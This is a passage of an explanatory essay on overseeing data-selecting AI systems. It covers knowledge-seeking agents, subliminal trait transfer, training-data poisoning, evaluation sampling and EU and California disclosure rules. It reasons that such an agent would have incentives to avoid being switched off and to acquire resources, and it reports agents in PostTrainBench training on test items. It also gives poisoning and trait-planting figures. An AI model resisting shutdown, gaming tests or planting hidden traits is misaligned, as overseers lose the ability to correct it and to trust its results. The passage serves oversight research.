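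The agent also has to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar and ask for help. The algorithms in the proofs do this by design, but language models often fail to ask, even when they can tell that a request is ambiguous.

### Agents that only want to know

In all these designs, the agent explores to earn rewards. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed an agent with no external rewards, whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible, so it never has to choose between exploring and exploiting.

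Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes two versions of the knowledge-seeking agent. The entropy-seeking agent looks for observations it can't predict, so it can get stuck in front of a noisy television, as some curious agents do. The information-seeking agent maximises expected information gain about how the world works. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, proved that their version of the information-seeking agent doesn't count noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

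One argument that seeking knowledge is safer than seeking rewards is that the agent gains nothing by fooling itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent control what it observes. A reward-seeking agent could set the box to always show the highest reward, but a knowledge-seeking agent has no use for it, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it chose itself. Of the four kinds of agent they compared, they found that only the knowledge-seeking one behaved completely as expected.

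An agent that pursues knowledge honestly can still be dangerous to people. More telescopes, laboratories and computers would let it learn more, so it has a reason to acquire them. *MISR* (2024), a set of tests in which language models explore unfamiliar computer systems, notes that seeking knowledge can be part of seeking power.

The proof about traps also supports this worry. The agent avoids an inescapable trap because it could learn little or nothing more there. An agent that understood its off switch would have the same reason to avoid being switched off, since that would also limit what it could learn. Its goal also gives it no reason to avoid harming others. Releasing a new virus in a city, for example, would be very informative and wouldn't trap the agent.

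Two limits weaken the agent's incentive to explore. If its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, and if it plans just ten steps ahead, it gains little from building a laboratory. But an agent uncertain about the whole physical world would have a great deal to learn before the incentive faded, and a short planning horizon would make it a poor scientist. The results on noise and delusion show that the agent pursues its goal reliably, but they give no reason to think the goal is harmless.

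### Changing the data that will come

A learner can also improve its score by changing what it will have to learn. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study this using the example of a system that recommends articles and is judged by how well it predicts users' clicks. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour change the data.

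Suppose half the users are easy to predict, with 90% accuracy, and half are hard, with 60%. The average is 75%. If the recommendations annoy half of the hard users and they leave, the average rises to 80%, even though the system is no better at predicting any individual user. The system could have a similar effect by changing users' tastes.

Whether a system learns to influence who uses it depends on how people train it. If each update rewards only today's accuracy, the system gains nothing from changing who visits tomorrow. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and warn that a change to the training method can reveal it. For example, a developer might run ten versions for a month and keep the most accurate one. This favours any version that happens to drive away users for whom it is less accurate, even if nobody intended that and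 no single update rewarded it.

A system that picks its own training data has more ways to inflate its measured accuracy, since each choice affects the data it gets later. For example, an agent that chooses which patients to follow up could stop following those whose outcomes are hard to predict. Testing it on a random sample of all the original patients, rather than only those it still follows, would reveal the problem.

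### Prediction without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that has knowledge but no goals. It would explain observations and estimate probabilities without acting on the world. One proposed use is as a guardrail for other systems, where it would estimate the probability that an action causes harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit set by people.

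Calculating expected information gain requires only predictions, so a system of this kind could help to choose experiments without wanting any particular result:

1. Scientists list the possible experiments and the theories they want to compare.
2. The Scientist AI predicts the results of each experiment under each theory.
3. An ordinary program calculates the information gain.
4. The Scientist AI estimates each experiment's probability of causing harm, and the program removes those above the limit.
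5. The scientists choose from the rest.

Suppose one experiment would yield 0.8 bits of information with a 2% chance of a dangerous leak, and another would yield 0.6 bits with a 0.01% chance. If the chance of a leak must stay below 0.1%, only the second experiment is allowed. An agent that sought only knowledge would run the first, unless a leak might also reduce what it could learn later.

One objection is that goals could return unnoticed. People act on the system's predictions, which changes the world and the data later collected from it. If training rewards accuracy on those data, it may favour self-fulfilling predictions, just as it may favour a recommender that makes its users predictable. For example, if the system predicts that an experiment will fail, the laboratory may cancel its funding and so cause it to fail.

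Bengio and colleagues propose fixing the training objective so that it doesn't depend on interactions with the real world. They also propose restricting the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, because a prediction that nobody reads can't cause the outcome it predicts. They present these measures as ways to reduce the risk that goals emerge, not as a proof that they can't.

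The measures also apply only to the predictor. If a laboratory left out the fifth step and automatically ran the top-ranked experiment, the whole system would be a knowledge-seeking agent with a safety filter, even if the predictor inside it had no goals. Its safety would depend on the estimates of harm, which are likely to be least reliable for experiments unlike any that people have tried. In those cases, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent would avoid the action or call its mentor.

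## Oversight of a system that specialises in choosing data

A knowledge-seeking agent chooses its experiments, carries them out and learns from the results. Developers can also separate these jobs and assign the first to a selector, a component or model that decides which data a learner receives. The learner may be another model or the selector's own next version. The selector's mistakes show up in the learner's behaviour, possibly months later, so it is harder to judge the selector by watching what it does.

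### Three kinds of selector

The more freedom a system has in selecting data, the less an overseer can check in advance. A scorer ranks the examples in a fixed pool, as filters for web text do. A question writer, like the Challenger in R-Zero, composes its own queries. A collecting agent, like those in PostTrainBench, looks for data on the open web.

| Selector | What an overseer can inspect | Earliest useful check |
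|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Every example in the pool, including rejected ones, and every score | Before training starts |
| Question writer | Every question and answer, but not the questions it could have asked instead | Before a question reaches whoever answers it |
| Collecting agent | Its searches and saved copies of the pages it opened, but not the pages it never found | Before each action, since a request to a website can have effects of its own |

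An overseer can check a scorer by rerunning it on the same pool, or by comparing its choices with a random sample from that pool. Neither check works well for an agent that collects its own data. Pages change, search results vary from run to run, and some authors write pages to attract such agents. Nobody can draw a random sample of everything the agent might have found.

Agents with broad access also sometimes use data they are not allowed to use. In PostTrainBench, some agents trained on test items. An overseer therefore has to compare what the agent collected with what it was allowed to collect.

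### The case for a separate selector

If all training data pass through one component, overseers can record, approve or stop them there. They can save each batch with its scores, hold it until someone has looked at a sample, and discard it before it affects the learner. When a single general agent searches, filters, trains and evaluates in one session, its decisions about data are much harder to find among thousands of other actions.

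Overseers can also test the selector by itself. They might add 100 unsuitable examples to a pool of a million and count how many the selector picks. Or they might train two copies of a small learner, one on the selector's choices and one on a random sample of the same size, and compare how the copies behave. That comparison measures what matters, which is how the selector's choices affect the learner's behaviour, but it only finds changes that someone thinks to look for.

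A data selector needs few abilities. It can score items without internet access and return only a list of item numbers, so it can't delete files or send messages. It can also wait as long as necessary for approval, whereas the theorems about asking for help require the mentor to answer immediately.

Human approval is probably the weakest of these safeguards. Reading 25,000 examples at one minute each takes more than 400 hours, and the DataComp-LM contest showed that reading examples may not reveal how they will affect a model.

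### How a small bias compounds

The main argument against specialisation is that a widely used selector shapes the later behaviour of every model trained on the data it chooses. If its own next version is one of those models, a bias in the selector's choices can also affect the choices that version makes.

Suppose 10% of a pool comes from source A, and the selector is 1.2 times as likely to pick an example from A as one from elsewhere. A's share of the first batch is then 11.8%. If each new pool has the same mix as the previous batch, for instance because the learner writes new examples like those it trained on, the odds of picking A rise by a factor of 1.2 every round. The last column of the table shows the effect of filling half of every batch with a random sample of the original pool.

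| Round | A's share with no original data | A's share with half original data |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11.8% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 21.7% | 11.9% |
| 10 | 40.8% | 12.1% |
| 20 | 81.0% | 12.1% |

An overseer who compares each round only with the one before will probably miss the growth. With samples of 500 examples, the step from 10% to 11.8% is smaller than the comparison's standard error of about 2 points. The difference between round 5 and the original pool is nearly 12 points, about five times the standard error. So overseers should keep the original pool and measure every round against it.

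The factor of 1.2 may not stay constant. A selector that skips material already learned would pick A less often as A's share grew, while one that favours data similar to its earlier choices would pick A more often. Mixing in original data limits the drift, but also limits how far the learner can move towards a better mix.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

In this example, an overseer could at least count the items from source A. Some influences are not visible in any single item. Cloud and colleagues described one in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. A typical experiment has four steps:

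1. The experimenter instructs a teacher model to love cats, then has it continue lists of random-looking numbers.
2. A program discards every answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format.
3. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. The experimenter asks the student to name its favourite animal.

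The student often names cats, although no cat appears anywhere in its training data.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains a small add-on to a model instead of changing all its weights, and the add-on's rank sets its size. In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, and in 13% when there was none.

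Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this account in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They adjusted the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for every rank, and the effect then fell steadily as rank rose instead of peaking in the middle. After training on 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Producing the effect takes far more data when all the weights are trained, but a developer of a large model may have that much.

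Feng and colleagues also tried penalties that keep a student close to its original weights. These strengthened the transfer of unwanted traits, which a developer might expect them to block.

Other experiments give conflicting results on when a trait can pass between unrelated models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models that shared neither starting weights nor architecture. It also found transfer in a small model whose weights were all trained. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether skill at counting letters could transfer. A student trained on text from a teacher skilled at counting gained 16.8 percentage points, while a control student stayed at the base model's level. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*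 (2026) confirmed the main finding but found essentially no effect in one of the models it tested, Ministral.

Together, the follow-ups show that the effect is real but unreliable. If the selector writes training data, using a different base model for it is a sensible precaution, though not a guarantee.

### Selection alone can pass on a trait

A model that only scores data can also pass its traits to a student, even though it doesn't write the data as the teachers in these experiments do. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student only on its own answers and a judge model's scores for them, and the student still picked up the judge's traits.

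Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, went further and used only existing preference data, in which each item has a preferred answer and a rejected one. They described a target behaviour in a system prompt, such as always replying in Spanish, and scored each item by how much the prompt increased a selector model's tendency to favour the preferred answer. For example, if the selector gives the preferred answer twice the probability of the rejected one without the prompt and 2.2 times with it, the item's score is the logarithm of 2.2/2, or about 0.1. They then trained a student model on the highest-scoring items, without the system prompt.

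The student replied in Spanish although the data contained no Spanish. The researchers had removed items directly related to the target behaviour, as Syla and Li (2026) explain in lecture notes with the same title. Each remaining item was only slightly more compatible with the behaviour than an average item, but the small effects added up. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 51% of the time looks fair after ten tosses, but 25,000 tosses would usually reveal the bias.

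*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) compared this kind of selection with random choice. A small selector picked 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs to encourage either flattery or hostility towards people. Training on the selected pairs strengthened the target trait more than training on random pairs did, and the effect also appeared in models unrelated to the selector.

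This weakens the argument that a scorer is safe because it can only return a list of numbers. Specifying which 25,000 of 740,000 pairs to keep takes about 158,000 bits, as much as an uncompressed text of about 3,000 words. Nothing suggests that ordinary scorers use this capacity to plant traits. People chose the trait on purpose in these experiments, which did not test how often a scorer that selects for quality passes on its own traits by accident.

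Auditors can look for such effects in the dataset as a whole. Hu, Koyejo and Potts's method, SALVE, searches for the system prompt that would best explain a dataset:

1. A program adjusts a list of numbers that takes the place of the system prompt until the model predicts the data as well as possible.
2. The model puts these numbers into words, one sentence at a time.
3. The program keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

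Given lists of numbers generated by teacher models that favoured a particular animal, SALVE identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs. A method in which GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts after reading examples never identified it. When preference pairs were selected to plant a trait, SALVE also found prompts matching that trait for nearly every model tested. It almost always returned generic prompts for random pairs.

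This makes SALVE a promising way to check the data a selector chooses before a model trains on it. But a single prompt can describe only the strongest effects in a dataset, and all the main tests used data designed to carry a trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports another method that identifies hidden traits and prevents their transfer without harming the student model's intended task.

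### How many documents it takes to affect a model

Outsiders can also influence a learner through data poisoning, in which they publish text and wait for a developer to collect it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

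At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest models. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

The number is not a universal threshold. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more serious behaviour and found that 2,500 documents among 100 billion tokens had only a weak effect, on 1.4% of test prompts. The choice of documents also matters. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) held the number of poisoned examples fixed and found that success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were used.

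The share of bad data seems to matter more than the count for damage to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that errors on clean text grow roughly as a power of the poisoned share. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted comments that favoured one of two rival names. When these comments made up 0.1% of the text, the smallest model preferred the favoured name 74% of the time, compared with 55% without them. Instruction training afterwards reduced the effect, more so in larger models.

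A selector can make poisoning easier or harder. Suppose a pool contains 300 poisoned documents and the developer keeps a tenth of the pool. Random choice would keep about 30 of them, well below the 100 that had no effect in Souly and colleagues' tests. A selector that rated these documents highly could keep all 300, more than the 250 that worked in those tests, while a good one would keep none. Overseers need to know how a selector treats rare documents written to get past it, and they can learn little about this from its average accuracy.

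### Choosing which cases people check

Overseers can use the same techniques. Someone with time to review 50 of an agent's 10,000 decisions can let a program choose the cases where a human answer would be most informative.

In *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) used this approach to find the best of several models for a task. Their program, Select-LLM, picks the questions on which the leading candidates disagree most, and a person supplies the right answers. If two candidates translate a sentence identically, a reference translation can't show which is better. After each answer, the program updates the probability that each model is the best. In simulations on 23 datasets with existing answers, Select-LLM always beat the strongest alternative and needed up to 81.8% fewer answers.

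Disagreement among the candidate models is a poor guide to mistakes they all share. If every model gives the same confident wrong answer about a drug dose, Select-LLM has no basis for selecting that case for review. The error may not change which model is best, but an overseer looking for dangerous errors would miss it. Reserving perhaps ten of the 50 reviews for randomly chosen cases would give some chance of finding it and a rough estimate of the overall error rate.

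### Choosing test questions

Running a full set of tests can be expensive: Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, cite a cost of $9,337 for running one large suite once. Their method estimates a model's score on the whole suite from a limited number of questions. It uses earlier models' results to predict which questions the new model will get right, and samples questions more often when their answers would be informative. It then corrects the estimate for this uneven sampling.

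Suppose a suite has 1,000 questions, and the predicted chance that the model answers correctly averages 70% across them. The program draws a question it had given the model a 60% chance of answering correctly, and the model gets it wrong, so the error is −0.6. The question was twice as likely to be drawn as under uniform choice, so the program halves the error to −0.3 and records 70% − 30% = 40% for this draw. The final estimate is the average over all the draws.

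A single draw is very inaccurate, but the average is unbiased. Bad predictions widen the margin of error without introducing bias. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the method matched the precision of uniform random choice with as few as a fifth of the questions. The guarantee on the margin of error is approximate, requires a large enough number of questions, and covers only the questions in the suite.

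In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of clever selection. They compared several ways to pick one subset of questions for all models, on 70 benchmarks. The table gives each method's average error, in percentage points, when it kept a tenth of the questions.

| Method | Text | Images and text | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.17 | 2.94 | 5.48 |
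| TinyBenchmarks | 3.26 | 2.88 | 5.96 |
| ZipBench | 3.03 | 3.28 | 5.53 |
| Anchor Points | 6.78 | 6.66 | 7.84 |
| BestRand (their method) | 2.67 | 2.61 | 4.82 |

BestRand draws many random subsets of questions, runs a few models that need little compute on a larger pool, and keeps the subset on which the models' scores are closest to their scores on the pool. On the text benchmarks, its error is about 16% lower than that of random choice, which is roughly what random choice would achieve with 40% more questions.

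The two results are compatible. Wu and colleagues choose each model's questions based on its answers so far, while Ling and colleagues need one subset that works for every model. Ling and colleagues did not test Wu and colleagues' method, and "up to five times" is the best case for that method. An organisation with a large archive of past results has good reason to try adaptive selection, but without one, random questions are a reasonable default.

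Choosing test questions at random has one weakness that matters for oversight. Language models tend to fail on the same questions because they share training data and designs, so a sample with too many easy questions makes all of them look better than they are. Ling and colleagues found that such large errors are rare but don't disappear when more models are tested.

An accurate average can also hide a rare failure. If one of 1,000 scenarios leads a model to do something dangerous, a random sample of 100 will leave it out 90% of the time, and even the average over all 1,000 will change by only 0.1 points. An overseer who is worried about such a scenario has to search for it, and should report the search separately from the average.

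### Rules on records of training data

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines since 2 August 2026.

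In the Commission's July 2025 template, developers report the types of data, the names of large public datasets, and whether they used synthetic data or data from users. For scraped web pages, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. A developer that keeps training a model must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data change it materially.

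The summary describes the contents of a training set, but not how a selector chose them. It need not give each website's share, the examples the selector rejected or the reasons for a choice. It also leaves out pages that an agent reads to answer a question but does not train on. With one round of selection a week, source A in the earlier example would grow from 10% to about 93% of the data in six months. The list of domains might not change, however, if A was already on it.

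The Act also requires technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can request but the public can't see. It must cover where the data came from and how the developer obtained and selected them. This is closer to what someone overseeing a data-selecting system needs, but a description of the selection method goes out of date whenever the system learns from its latest results, which may happen every week or every hour.

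Since January 2026, California's training-data law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a summary of their training data, including a notice if collection is ongoing. Readers can learn from the notice that the data may have changed, but not how.

Neither law requires a record of individual choices. To reconstruct those choices, an overseer would need the version of the selector that chose each batch, the candidates with their scores, any random draws, and copies of the data as they were at the time. For a scorer this takes little storage, since a million scores fill only a few megabytes. A collecting agent would have to save every page it opened, including those it rejected, and some of the saved pages will contain personal or copyrighted material that the developer may have no right to keep.
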